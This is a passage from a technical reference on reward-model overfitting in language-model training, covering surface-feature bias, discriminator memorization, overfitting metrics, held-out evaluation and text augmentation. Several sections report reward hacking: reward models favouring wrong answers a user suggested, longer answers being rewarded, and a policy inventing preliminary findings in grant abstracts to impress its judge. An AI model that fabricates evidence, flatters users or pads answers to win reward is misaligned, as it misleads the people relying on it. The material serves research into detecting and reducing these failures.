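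The same approach failed for agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise judge correctly, the five reward models preferred a wrong answer in 24–63% of cases when the user suggested it. Subtracting an "agreement direction" could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. Unlike length, agreement was not largely separable from quality in these networks.

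A reward model that relies on surface cues can also appear to judge quality if the benchmark contains the same cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searches for simple features associated with a label. In RewardBench 2's set of on-topic and off-topic answers, nine of the ten strongest features concerned properties such as length and formatting, not particular words. In the safety set, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00. In the set that tests exact instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. The analysis examined only the benchmark's text, not whether any reward model uses these features.

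In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), reward models that output a single score fell to 52.7% accuracy on writing preferences, where guessing gives 50%, once the benchmark removed differences in length, grammar and factual accuracy. Grammar and factual accuracy are part of quality, so the result does not show that these models had relied on surface features alone. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) suggests that reward models rely on more than surface features, since their preferences survived paraphrasing.

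These results show that finished reward models rely on surface features, but none of them compares models trained on pools of different sizes, so they don't show whether a smaller pool makes this worse.

### What more data cures

More data reduces sample memorization whatever the source of the labels. A phrase from one winning story stops helping the reward model predict winners once thousands of other stories win without it. The distinctions that remain useful depend on what the labels measure.

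With preference labels, more data moves the reward model toward whatever the annotators prefer. If they choose one kind of response over another with probability $p$, the Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of $\log(p/(1-p))$. Suppose they pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. With enough comparisons, a sufficiently flexible reward model will score the longer answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. Further comparisons by the same annotators only make this estimate more precise.

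Real preference data contains such biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer responses are over-represented among preferred ones and that agreement with a user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of human choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) investigates five biases (toward length, lists and similar structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness) and looks for their origins in the training data of widely used reward models. Fine-tuning on new examples designed to counter them reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by 6.9%. Changing the kind of data can therefore help where adding more of the same would not, though the gain was modest.

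A preference for a surface feature is not always clearly a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two methods of reducing the influence of length also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted a longer answer. Length is part of quality when someone asks for a detailed explanation, so a reward model has to learn when length matters.

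With discriminator labels, more data leaves every stable difference between teacher and policy, relevant or not. Suppose the teacher uses bold headings in 90% of its answers and the policy in 30%. The teacher is correct 90% of the time and the policy 80%, and headings are unrelated to correctness. Under the density-ratio formula for the ideal discriminator, the two properties add the following amounts to an answer's score:

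$$\text{headings: } \log\frac{0.9}{0.3} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 3.04, \qquad \text{correctness: } \log\frac{0.9}{0.8} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.81.$$

Even with unlimited data, this discriminator scores a wrong answer with headings higher than a correct one without them. This is not overfitting, because headings are better evidence than correctness of who wrote the answer.

Bou and colleagues deliberately produced the effect. They asked a policy for a plausible research abstract without naming a subject, while all 5,000 reference abstracts were biomedical. An abstract about astronomy would have satisfied the request equally well. As the judge and policy trained together, nearly all the policy's abstracts became biomedical. The judge had learned to use a stable difference in subject matter, unrelated to how well an abstract followed the instructions, and the policy learned to remove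 it.

Their experiment on grant proposals had a similar but less welcome result. The policy was given only the title of each proposal, yet its later abstracts supported their hypotheses with preliminary findings, which it had to invent. Real grant abstracts often mention such findings, so including them makes an abstract more convincing.

### What remains as the policy improves

Żołna and colleagues and Bou and colleagues make opposite predictions about which features matter as the policy improves. Żołna and colleagues argue that as a robot gets better at its task, its behavior stops distinguishing it from the expert, so the discriminator has to rely on irrelevant features. Bou and colleagues argue that a policy copies surface features first, so those features stop being informative and the judge has to rely on deeper differences.

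Both predictions follow because a discriminator can use only the differences that remain. In the example with headings, once the policy also uses them in 90% of its answers, an updated discriminator no longer rewards them, and only the 0.81 for correctness remains. A frozen discriminator would keep rewarding headings, much as GAD's frozen discriminator led to ever longer answers. If the policy had matched the teacher's accuracy first, an updated discriminator would reward only headings.

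Whether a cue persists depends largely on whether the policy can change it. A robot cannot change the color of its gripper, so a discriminator can keep using that color as a cue. Żołna and colleagues suggest that irrelevant cues may be a bigger problem for robots than for image GANs, because an image generator controls everything its discriminator sees. Like an image generator, a language model controls its whole output, so it can adopt a teacher's formatting. But it cannot change which reference answers the developers collected. If the discriminator recognizes those particular answers from memory, the policy has no general habit to copy, and the cue remains.

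### When the teacher is better than the policy

If the teacher's answers are better, similarity to them is a usable guide to quality, and developers don't need to know which differences matter. A policy that exactly matched the teacher's distribution of answers would also match its quality. It would copy the teacher's headings too, which would do little harm.

Results on tasks with checkable answers support this reply. In the multiplication experiment by Bou and colleagues, the policy reached 94.9% accuracy with the 4-billion-parameter judge, versus 93.8% with the exact checker. The method also worked for deriving a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure, where the policy reached 81.6% accuracy with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 67.9% with a checker. Larger judges' scores also tracked the size of the policy's errors more closely, though nobody had told them which answers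 were nearly right.

These tasks favored the method because an answer that is only a number or a formula leaves little room for style. The judge's instructions also helped, since they described the multiplication references as exact products and stated what a valid solution to the arithmetic puzzles had to do. The feature-counting example does not include this help. Smaller judges did worse. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters reached 86.1% on multiplication, and one with 1.7 billion reached 71.8% on the puzzles, compared with 87.8% for the largest judge. Each task used one fixed reference set of 5,000 to 20,000 examples, so Bou and colleagues did not test whether the method works with a small pool.

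The puzzle results also suggest that a judge can use signs of who wrote a solution without ruining the training. GPT-5.5, another language model, wrote the reference solutions, and most puzzles have several valid solutions. At the end of training, the judge could tell the references from generated solutions, perhaps partly because GPT-5.5 tends to choose different ones. The policy's accuracy still rose above the accuracy achieved with the exact checker.

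For open-ended chat, the evidence comes from GAD. Ye and colleagues asked people to compare GAD students with the original models and with models fine-tuned on the teacher's answers. In almost all of these comparisons, people preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, but GPT-4o gave it lower scores, so the GAD student's advantage did not come from copying the teacher's wording.

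The source of the improvement is harder to identify. Ye and colleagues credit GAD with capturing the teacher's "global stylistic characteristics", which could mean better organization or merely familiar style. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. The student also scored slightly higher than the teacher, 52.1 against 51.7. Resemblance to the teacher alone cannot explain either result, and graders may have favored the longer answers. Ye and colleagues did not try a smaller set of prompts.

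The reply also depends on the policy getting close to the teacher in every respect, and in practice the policy may copy only the easy features. The reply doesn't apply at all when the discriminator has memorized its pool, because a discriminator that recognizes 500 particular answers isn't measuring likeness to the teacher. It would be as likely to reject the teacher's next answer as the policy's.

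Developers can sometimes remove authorship as a cue by changing which examples count as good. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, label the policy's answers good when their final result matches the expert's. They label the policy's wrong answers bad, along with deliberately corrupted versions of the expert's reasoning. Both labels then cover text from the policy and the expert, so authorship alone no longer predicts the label, although traces of the corruption might. The method requires a final result to compare with the expert's, which essays and advice don't have.

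## How can this overfitting be detected during training?

A reward model that has memorized its pool of recent samples scores the outputs it trained on differently from held-out outputs of the same policy. Researchers who train image generators reduced a similar comparison to a single number, which can be adapted to reward models. Detecting reliance on surface features requires other tests, and only quality labels can show conclusively whether the model relies on them.

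### Two measures from image GANs

In their experiments on small sets of faces, Karras and colleagues defined two measures of how far a discriminator has overfitted. Both average the discriminator's raw scores over 256 images, where a positive score means "real":

$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{held-out}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{generated}}]}, \qquad r_t = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\text{train}})].$$

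For both, 0 means no overfitting and 1 means complete overfitting.

The first measure, $r_v$, compares the discriminator's average score for held-out real images with its averages for training images and generated images. It is 0 if the held-out images have the same average score as the training images, and 1 if they have the same average as the generated images. For example, if the average score is 2.0 for training images, 0.5 for held-out images and −1.0 for generated images, then $r_v = (2.0 - 0.5)/(2.0 - (-1.0)) = 0.5$.

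The second measure, $r_t$, needs no held-out images. It is the share of training images with a positive score minus the share with a negative one, so if 80% score above zero and the rest score below, $r_t$ is 0.6. Karras and colleagues preferred it because holding out images shrinks a training set that is already small. They used each measure to adjust the discriminator's training automatically, and both worked.

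But $r_t$ measures overfitting less directly, because it also rises when the discriminator detects an actual flaw in every generated image. If such a discriminator outputs 2 for every real image, including held-out ones, and −2 for every generated one, $r_v$ is 0 but $r_t$ is 1.

### Adapting $r_v$ to a reward model

A reward model's small pool is usually the policy's outputs, so the held-out group has to come from there. The adaptation that follows is this reference's own, and it has no experiments behind it:

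$$r_v^{\text{policy}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{held-out}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{trained-on}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{reference}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{trained-on}}]}.$$

Suppose the reward model's scores average 2.0 for reference answers, −2.0 for policy outputs used in training, and −0.5 for held-out fresh outputs. The measure is $1.5/4 = 0.375$, which is how far the held-out average lies along the range from the trained-on average to the reference average. At 1, the reward model would score new outputs as highly as references on average.

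One complication is that the Bradley–Terry loss lets the scores shift by a different constant for each prompt. If the trained-on and held-out outputs answer different prompts, the raw averages may differ for that reason alone. Taking gaps within each prompt removes the constants. Let $G$ be the average of the reference's score minus the output's score on the same prompt. Then

$$r_v^{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{held-out}}}{G_{\text{trained-on}}} = 1 - \frac{2.5}{4} = 0.375.$$

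This form also works when annotators compare two fresh outputs with no references. $G$ is then the winner's score minus the loser's. If $G$ averages 4 on training pairs and 1 on held-out pairs, the measure is 0.75.

If developers hold out only new outputs to old prompts, the reward model has already trained on the reference answers. If it has memorized them, it will score them highly and keep the gap wide, which hides the overfitting. Holding out whole prompts, together with their references, tests for both kinds of memorization.

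The ratio becomes unreliable when the policy nearly matches the references, because the denominator approaches zero. A few extreme scores can also dominate the averages, so it helps to check the share of pairs ranked correctly too.

### Why $r_t$ does not carry over

Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the sign of a score is uninformative because zero has no special meaning. For example, if references score around 2 and policy outputs around −2, subtracting 10 from every score changes $r_t$ on the references from 1 to −1 without changing the order of any pair.

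Some image GANs have the same problem. *The relativistic discriminator* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2018) proposed a discriminator that estimates the probability that a real image is more realistic than a generated one. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(C(x_{\text{real}}) - C(x_{\text{generated}}))$, where $C$ is the raw score (*A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks*, 2020). GAD uses the same loss on answers. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) describes a competitive image generator built on this loss, so the problem comes from the loss and not from text.

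One of Jiang and colleagues' variants of $r_t$ comes closer to a pairwise measure. It equals the share of real images with positive scores minus the share of generated images with positive scores, so it uses both groups, but it still depends on where the scores' zero point is.

Developers can give the discriminator's scores a meaningful zero by training it to classify each answer separately as the teacher's or the student's. When Ye and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter student, the student scored 47.9 on the main test set, compared with 48.9 under the Bradley–Terry loss. This method doesn't work with preference labels, because they only record which of two responses is better.

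The nearest substitute for $r_t$ is accuracy on the training pairs. Averaging the sign of each pair's gap gives the share ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, so 80% accuracy corresponds to 0.6. This average is harder to interpret than $r_t$ because a reward model with good labels should rank most of its training pairs correctly, whereas a discriminator facing a very good generator should have an $r_t$ near 0. A reward model may also fit 1,000 pairs perfectly even with random labels, as Cover's formula showed, so training accuracy is useful only when compared with accuracy on held-out pairs.

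### Accuracy just before each update

When a reward model trains on every new batch, developers can use each batch as a held-out test by measuring the model's accuracy on it before training. GAD's discriminator averaged 89.4% accuracy in the run measured by Ma and colleagues, which it could not have reached if it had only memorized old student answers.

The teacher answers in these pairs were probably not new, however. If the test drew on GAD's training answers, the discriminator had already seen each of them once or twice. Ma and colleagues describe the prompts in another of their tests as held out but don't say this about the teacher answers here. The discriminator can rank a pair correctly just by recognizing the teacher's answer, whatever the student wrote. Repeating the test with unused teacher answers would show whether it relied on recognition. A jump in accuracy at the start of a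 new epoch would be a warning sign that is easier to check for.

Even if the accuracy held up on new teacher answers, that would not show that the discriminator had learned about quality. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned classifier could tell with high accuracy which language model had written a text, even when instructions controlled the length and format of the answers. An accuracy of 89% is about what one might expect from a discriminator that recognizes only authorship.

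Low accuracy before an update is also ambiguous, because the reward model may have memorized earlier outputs or become outdated, as in the work of Ackermann and colleagues. Measuring accuracy again after the update, on both the outputs used for training and held-out outputs from the same policy, distinguishes these two causes. The figures below are invented to show the patterns.

| Before the update, new outputs | After, trained-on outputs | After, held-out outputs | Likely explanation |
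|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 88% | the reward model was stale and the update fixed it |
| 60% | 98% | 62% | sample memorization |
| 90% | 92% | 90% | the distinctions carry over, but may concern quality or surface features |
| 52% | 54% | 51% | the policy matches the references, or the reward model has stopped learning |

The last row can be good news. *Distillation without the dark* (Baseten, 2026) points out that no discriminator can beat chance once a student matches its teacher. Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, replicated GAD with about 20,000 teacher answers, a tenth of the original number. The discriminator's average score for the student rose steadily, and Baseten took this as a sign that the student was learning to fool it. But the scores have an arbitrary zero point, so those for teacher and student answers can rise together. The gap between them would have been better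 evidence. Baseten's separate grading by GPT-4o did find that the student had improved.

### Tests for surface features

The simplest test is to measure how well a small classifier can predict the label from length and formatting alone. Developers compute a few of these features for each response and train the classifier on the differences within each pair. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters to measure length and line breaks to measure paragraphing. *Patterning in Practice* adds features such as the number of words in capitals. Counts are important because a search for particular words would miss most of the predictive features that *UNMASK* found in RewardBench 2.

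Suppose the reward model ranks 89% of held-out pairs correctly. If the format-only classifier reaches 87%, surface features could explain nearly all of the reward model's success, though this doesn't prove it uses them. If the classifier reaches 55%, the reward model must be using something else, which could still be a stock phrase. With human labels, the classifier normally scores a little above 50%. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an estimate that a preference for length alone reproduces 57.1% of human choices in one large collection of chatbot comparisons and 57.7% in another.

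Developers can check whether the reward model depends on these features by testing it on held-out pairs whose responses have similar length and formatting. If its accuracy stays near 89%, it doesn't need them. If accuracy drops toward 50%, it probably does, though matched responses may also be closer in quality and so harder to rank. Developers can measure how much harder by having people rank the same pairs. The test also only detects dependence on features that developers thought to match. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that a reward model corrected for length is likely to rely more on agreement with the user or a confident tone, which length-matched pairs wouldn't reveal.

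Matching discards most of a small held-out set. *DynaCF* (2026) avoids this by rewriting the preferred response to neutralize its formatting, wordiness or tone without changing its content. It then records how much the score gap changes and whether the rejected response now scores higher. If the preferred response scores 3.0 and the rejected one 1.0, and the preferred one drops to 0.6 without its headings, the gap changes by 2.4 and the preference flips. The method can mislead developers who use it as a test, because it counts a flip whenever the rejected response scores higher after the rewrite, even if it already did before. It also gives a pair with no valid rewrite a sensitivity of zero, which makes the reward model look more robust.

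Testing the reward model on outputs from a different policy can show whether the distinctions it learned are specific to one policy's habits. A discriminator that depends on the current policy's use of "Certainly" will fail on a policy that never uses the word. Success on the second policy rules out this kind of dependence, but failure doesn't prove it, since the reward model may just be inaccurate on unfamiliar text. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes reward models trained on outputs from the policy itself or from one of two other language models. All of them improved on validation data from their own source, but the ones trained on another model's outputs brought no improvement on the final tasks. Good held-out accuracy on one model's outputs may therefore be of little use when training a different model. Failing this test may do no harm if the reward model only has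 to guide the current policy for the next few hundred steps. A more demanding test is to train a new policy from scratch with the reward model.

Testing whether a reward model has learned to judge quality requires trusted quality labels. The most informative test pairs are two fresh outputs from the same policy, ranked by careful human judges or a gold reward. The reward model can't use authorship to rank these outputs, because the same policy wrote both. These pairs also match the comparisons that GRPO makes. A discriminator that separates teacher from student 89% of the time but agrees with people on only 52% of these pairs has mostly learned to recognize authorship. Agreement of 70% would mean that it has also learned something about quality. People sometimes disagree with each other too, so the rate at which they agree is a realistic ceiling for the reward model.

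Wolf and colleagues point out that average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses, which have the most influence on the policy. Developers with few trusted labels should therefore use some of them on these responses. Trusted labels also help identify which features cause the errors. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 preference pairs per reward model and proposes explanations for the reward model's choices. It keeps an explanation as a possible bias only if the reward model contradicted a clear human preference and if edits to the responses, in both directions, supported the explanation.

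### How precise is a small held-out set?

If a reward model ranks a share $p$ of $n$ independent held-out pairs correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 200 pairs and 70% accuracy this is 6.4 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 76%.

| Held-out pairs | Margin of error at 70% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
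| 200 | ±6 points |
| 500 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Two hundred pairs are enough to detect a reward model that scores 98% on its training pairs and 65% on held-out ones, but not to establish that accuracy has fallen from 73% to 70% between two separate sets. Testing two versions of a reward model on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs that exactly one version gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If the newer version corrects 15 of the older one's mistakes on 200 pairs and makes 5 new ones, accuracy rises by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. With two separate sets of 200, the margin would be about 9 points.

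Pairs that share a prompt carry less information than independent pairs. GAD compares eight student answers with one teacher answer for each prompt, so 200 pairs may come from only 25 prompts. If results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is the number of pairs divided by $1 + 7 \times 0.3 = 3.1$. The 200 pairs then carry as much information as about 65 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 11 points.

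The adapted $r_v$ also has sampling error. In the example with average gaps of 4 and 2.5, suppose the individual held-out gaps have a standard deviation of 3. With 200 independent pairs, the value of 0.375 has a margin of error of about 0.10.

### The cost of holding data out

Setting aside 200 of 1,000 labelled comparisons leaves the reward model with 800, which could worsen the overfitting that developers are trying to measure. Losing training data is often less of a problem for a policy's outputs than it was for the face photographs, because the policy can always generate more. When a discriminator is trained to tell the policy's outputs from a teacher's, each new output is labelled automatically. Developers could keep one of GRPO's eight answers to each prompt out of the discriminator's training and still use it to train the policy. This tests the discriminator only on new answers to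 familiar prompts, so they would need to hold out some prompts and teacher answers too.

Human comparisons cost more, but developers can still train on the ones they hold out. They can hold out a fifth of each round's comparisons, measure the reward model on them, and add them to the training set in the next round. This suits training on all rounds together, the method that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, because a reward model trained only on the latest round would never use the held-out fifth.

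Cross-validation is another way to save labels. Developers split the pool into five parts and train five reward models, each on four of the parts, then test each model on the part it didn't see. Every comparison serves as held-out data once, and a final reward model can still train on the whole pool. The result applies to the training procedure, not to the final reward model, and training the five models takes about four times as much computation as training the final one. That is practical for a 70-million-parameter reward model retrained once per round, but hardly for a 7-billion-parameter discriminator updated at every step.

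Trusted quality labels go out of date as the policy changes, so a set collected at the start of training may be of little use for evaluating the reward model near the end. A developer who can collect 200 labels can collect them all at once, with a margin of error of 6 points, or collect 50 at each of four stages, with a margin of 13 points each time. The smaller sets would miss a gradual decline but could still detect a fall in the reward model's agreement with people from 75% to near chance.

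## Can adaptive augmentation be carried over from images to text?

Adaptive augmentation reduces overfitting in a GAN by randomly altering every image the discriminator sees, and its mathematics also applies to some alterations of text. The full method is hard to carry over because a small change to a text can reverse which of two answers is better, and because a reward model usually scores the policy's text unaltered. Among the augmentation methods designed for text reward models, RRM and Crome raised accuracy on large fixed datasets. However, neither adjusts the strength of its augmentation to measured overfitting, and their main experiments did not use small pools of recent policy samples.

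### Altering every image the discriminator sees

Augmentation randomly alters training samples so that a network cannot rely on their exact form. An image classifier trained on rotated photographs learns to recognize objects at any angle, but a GAN trained on them learns to generate rotated photographs, so an alteration meant only for training leaks into its output.

In adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), Karras and colleagues avoid leaks by altering the generated images as well as the real ones, including when training the generator. Each image passes through a fixed sequence of alterations, such as flips, rotations, shifts and color changes, each applied with probability $p$. The final version has 12 alterations, so only about 7% of images ($0.8^{12}$) reach the discriminator unaltered at $p = 0.2$, and only about 1 in 4,000 at $p = 0.5$.

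A controller adjusts $p$ during training based on $r_t$, the share of real training images with a positive score minus the share with a negative one.

1. Training starts with $p = 0$.
2. After every four batches of 64 images, the controller computes $r_t$.
3. If $r_t$ is above 0.6, the controller raises $p$ by a fixed step. If $r_t$ is below 0.6, it lowers $p$ by the same step, but never below zero.

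Karras and colleagues chose the step so that $p$ could rise from 0 to 1 over 500,000 images. Each adjustment covers 256 images, so the step is $256/500{,}000$, or about 0.0005. A full run uses 25 million images, so $p$ can go from 0 to 1 in 2% of a run.

### Results by dataset size

Before adding the controller, Karras and colleagues tested many fixed values of $p$. With 2,000 faces, strong augmentation gave the best results, and nearly all the benefit came from flips, shifts, rotations and other geometric changes. High values of $p$ helped less with 10,000 faces. With 140,000, every kind of augmentation made the generated images worse. Strong augmentation also slowed training.

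The controller did better than the best fixed $p$ at each dataset size compared. A fixed $p$ tended to be too strong early in training, when the discriminator had not yet overfitted, and too weak later. With ADA, training no longer diverged at any dataset size. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation*, ADA cut StyleGAN2's FID by nearly 80% with both 1,000 and 5,000 faces. *StyleGAN-Human* (2022) reports a separate test on datasets of 10,000 to 230,000 images of people. ADA helped with fewer than 40,000 images but did not fully make up for the missing data.

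It is less clear that the augmentation has to be adaptive. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) describes a similar method with a fixed set of alterations, and the method's FID on the same faces was close to ADA's.

| Training faces | No augmentation | Fixed augmentation | ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.2 | 25.7 | 21.3 |
| 5,000 | 26.6 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 14.8 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
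| 30,000 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 5.5 |

The comparison is inexact because the two methods probably started from different baselines. The survey lists the same ADA figures beside a much worse baseline. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from altering all the images, and adjusting $p$ mainly removes the need to search for a good value.

Karras and colleagues also had the controller set the strength of dropout, which adds random disturbances inside the discriminator without changing the images. Dropout would be the easiest of these methods to carry over to text because it does not change the words, but it did significantly worse than ADA.

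### When an alteration leaks

ADA works only if the original distribution can be recovered from the altered one. Let $x$ be the distribution of generated images, $y$ the distribution of real ones, and $\mathcal{T}$ the effect of the alterations on a distribution. Training pushes the generator toward $\mathcal{T}x = \mathcal{T}y$. If $\mathcal{T}$ is invertible, this equality holds only when $x = y$, so the generator has to produce unaltered images. If the alterations make two different distributions identical, the generator may learn the wrong one.

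The original distribution of images can still be learned after an alteration that makes individual images unrecoverable. For example, if it turns a random 90% of images completely black, nobody can restore those images, but the other 10% still follow the original distribution.

Rotation is an example of how the condition can fail. Suppose all the real faces are upright, and with probability $p$ the alteration turns an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal chance. The altered images are then upright with probability $(1-p) + p/4$ and at each of the other angles with probability $p/4$. At $p = 0.8$, 40% are upright and 20% are at each other angle. The discriminator could detect a generator that produced only sideways faces, because its 40% would be at the wrong angle. At $p = 1$, 25% of the images are at each angle whichever way the original faces pointed, so the generator does equally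 well with upright or sideways faces.

Recovering the original share of an angle means reversing the formula:

$$\text{original share} = \frac{\text{altered share} - p/4}{1-p}.$$

Dividing by $1-p$ magnifies any error in the altered share, fivefold at $p = 0.8$ and twentyfold at $p = 0.95$, so with a limited number of images the condition can fail in practice before $p$ reaches 1. Karras and colleagues found that generated faces were always upright when $p$ was below about 0.85, but at higher values the generator sometimes started with the wrong orientation and only partly corrected it. Color changes behaved similarly, and they concluded that leaks are unlikely when $p$ is below 0.8.

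Their controller has no such upper limit. With 2,000 faces, it applied the alterations almost all the time by the end of training, and FID had begun to worsen when $p$ passed about 0.5. Stopping the overfitting would have required augmentation strong enough to leak into the generated images.

### Stripping the formatting from answers

One simple way to alter text is to have a program remove headings, bold type and lists. This alteration is a projection, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing, since the formatting is already gone. Karras and colleagues prove that projections do not leak as long as some samples stay unaltered. Blanking out a random stretch of words is also a projection, but its closest counterpart for images, blanking out a rectangle, was among the alterations that helped little with 2,000 faces.

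Suppose a teacher formats 60% of its answers and the policy 30%. If a program strips the formatting from each answer with probability 0.5, the shares fall to 30% and 15%. Dividing by 0.5 gives the original shares back, so the difference is still detectable, but detecting it takes more answers. For shares $a$ and $b$, the expected difference reaches twice its standard error when each source provides

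$$n = \frac{4\,[a(1-a) + b(1-b)]}{(a-b)^2}$$

answers.

| Probability of stripping | Formatted teacher answers | Formatted policy answers | Answers needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 20 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 15% | 60 |
| 0.8 | 12% | 6% | 180 |
| 0.9 | 6% | 3% | 380 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

This drawback is more serious when the fresh pool is small. With 100 answers from each source, a discriminator could detect the difference in formatting at $p = 0.5$ but probably not at 0.8, even though in theory the augmentation doesn't leak at either value.

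The example also shows that ADA cannot stop the discriminator from relying on formatting in general. An alteration that doesn't leak preserves every stable difference between the two sources, so an ideal discriminator still rewards formatting at $p = 0.5$. Random stripping does make particular answers harder to memorize, since their form changes from one pass to the next. To stop the discriminator from relying on formatting, developers would have to strip it from every answer, which is a deliberate leak.

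The limit of 0.8 does not hold for every alteration of text, so each new alteration needs its own check. For example, a program might swap "big" and "large" wherever either word appears. If it makes each swap with probability 0.5, the two words become equally common in any text, and the writer's original preference is lost. At 0.9 the preference is recoverable again, because most occurrences have been swapped.

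### Altered labels and unaltered scoring

ADA's labels record where an image came from, and rotating a photograph does not change its source. Labels also record the source when a discriminator separates a teacher's answers from a student's, as in GAD. Deleting the word "not" from a teacher's answer leaves its label correct because the teacher still wrote the original, and the student's answers undergo the same kind of deletion.

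A preference label records which of two answers is better, and altering the answers can make the label wrong. Suppose one answer correctly says that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, and the other says 1973. Swapping the last two digits in both answers makes the preferred answer wrong and the rejected one right, but the label stays the same. Milder alterations carry some of this risk too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* warns that a language model asked to reword an answer may also change its quality.

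A second difficulty is that developers usually alter text only while training the reward model, and then have it score the policy's responses as written. ADA's guarantee holds only when altered outputs are compared with altered references, so it does not apply here. If training on altered text makes the reward model ignore some property, the policy may drift in that property. Karras and colleagues saw this kind of leak in balanced consistency regularization, which alters images only when training the discriminator. When the alteration was a shift of up to eight pixels, the generated faces were no longer properly centered.

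Whether the drift does harm depends on the property. If the reward model has learned to ignore length, the policy may write longer or shorter answers than before, but padding them no longer raises its reward. Developers often want this result, except for prompts where length matters. If the reward model has learned to ignore numbers because augmentation changed them at random, the policy can give the wrong date or dose without losing reward.

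Developers could follow ADA more closely by altering every response just before the reward model scores it, including during the policy's training. This is easier for text than for images in one respect. A GAN's generator learns from gradients that pass through the alterations, so Karras and colleagues had to make every alteration differentiable. Reinforcement learning needs only the final score, so any program could alter the text.

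Augmenting responses before scoring them makes the reward noisier. Two equally good responses may get different scores because one lost its headings and the other did not, and GRPO would train the policy on that difference as if it reflected quality. Applying the same augmentation to all eight responses to a prompt would remove some of this noise. This would work for stripping formatting but not for deleting random words, because the same deletion can remove a filler word from one response and the answer from another.

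### Pairing answers with the wrong prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, augment a set of comparisons without changing a word of any response. They start from one comparison, with its prompt, winner and loser, and draw two others at random, which adds four responses written for other prompts. The six responses form 15 pairs under the first prompt:

- One pair is the original comparison and keeps its label.
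- In eight pairs, only one response was written for the prompt, and that response wins.
- In six pairs, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie.

The new pairs weaken the link between winning and features that have nothing to do with the prompt. Suppose headings appear in 60% of winners and 40% of losers. In the eight mixed pairs, each side contains former winners and former losers equally often, so headings appear in 50% of both. Across all nine pairs that have a winner, the difference in how often winners and losers have headings shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 2.

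This approach would produce 14 new comparisons for every original one, most of them too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the new comparisons with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 comparisons to 2.4 million, so roughly a third of the scored comparisons passed the filter.

On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features matter less in mathematics and code. When the new reward model picked the best of 64 responses to each prompt, the average length of the chosen responses fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5%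 to 62.8%.

Liu and colleagues argue that the extra pairs remove the influence of irrelevant features, but a reward model trained with these pairs could still rely on headings when both responses fit the prompt. If it otherwise preferred the response that fits, it would agree with the mixed pairs and the ties, and it would predict the original comparisons as well as before.

Their test with a planted feature suggests that the network does not fully exploit this exception. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to new responses at random and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained on the extra pairs was less likely than the ordinary one to pick a response with the phrase.

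With a fresh pool of 1,000 comparisons, this method could add up to 14,000 more, all using the same 2,000 responses. A reward model could not then fit the data by memorizing that a particular response is good, because the same response loses under other prompts. But it could still memorize which of two suitable responses won in each original comparison. GRPO depends on these distinctions between suitable responses, and the extra pairs contain no new evidence about them.

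The method also assumes that even a losing response is acceptable for its own prompt. That may be false for fresh outputs, because an overoptimized policy can write responses that are no better than answers to a different question.

### Changing one aspect of quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, which deliberately changes the quality of answers. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. Crome labels the original as better than the worsened version and worse than the improved one. Edits that would otherwise make a preference label wrong thus become training data, provided that the rewrites change the answer as intended.

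Crome also pairs existing answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, as RRM does. For a tie between answers whose scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

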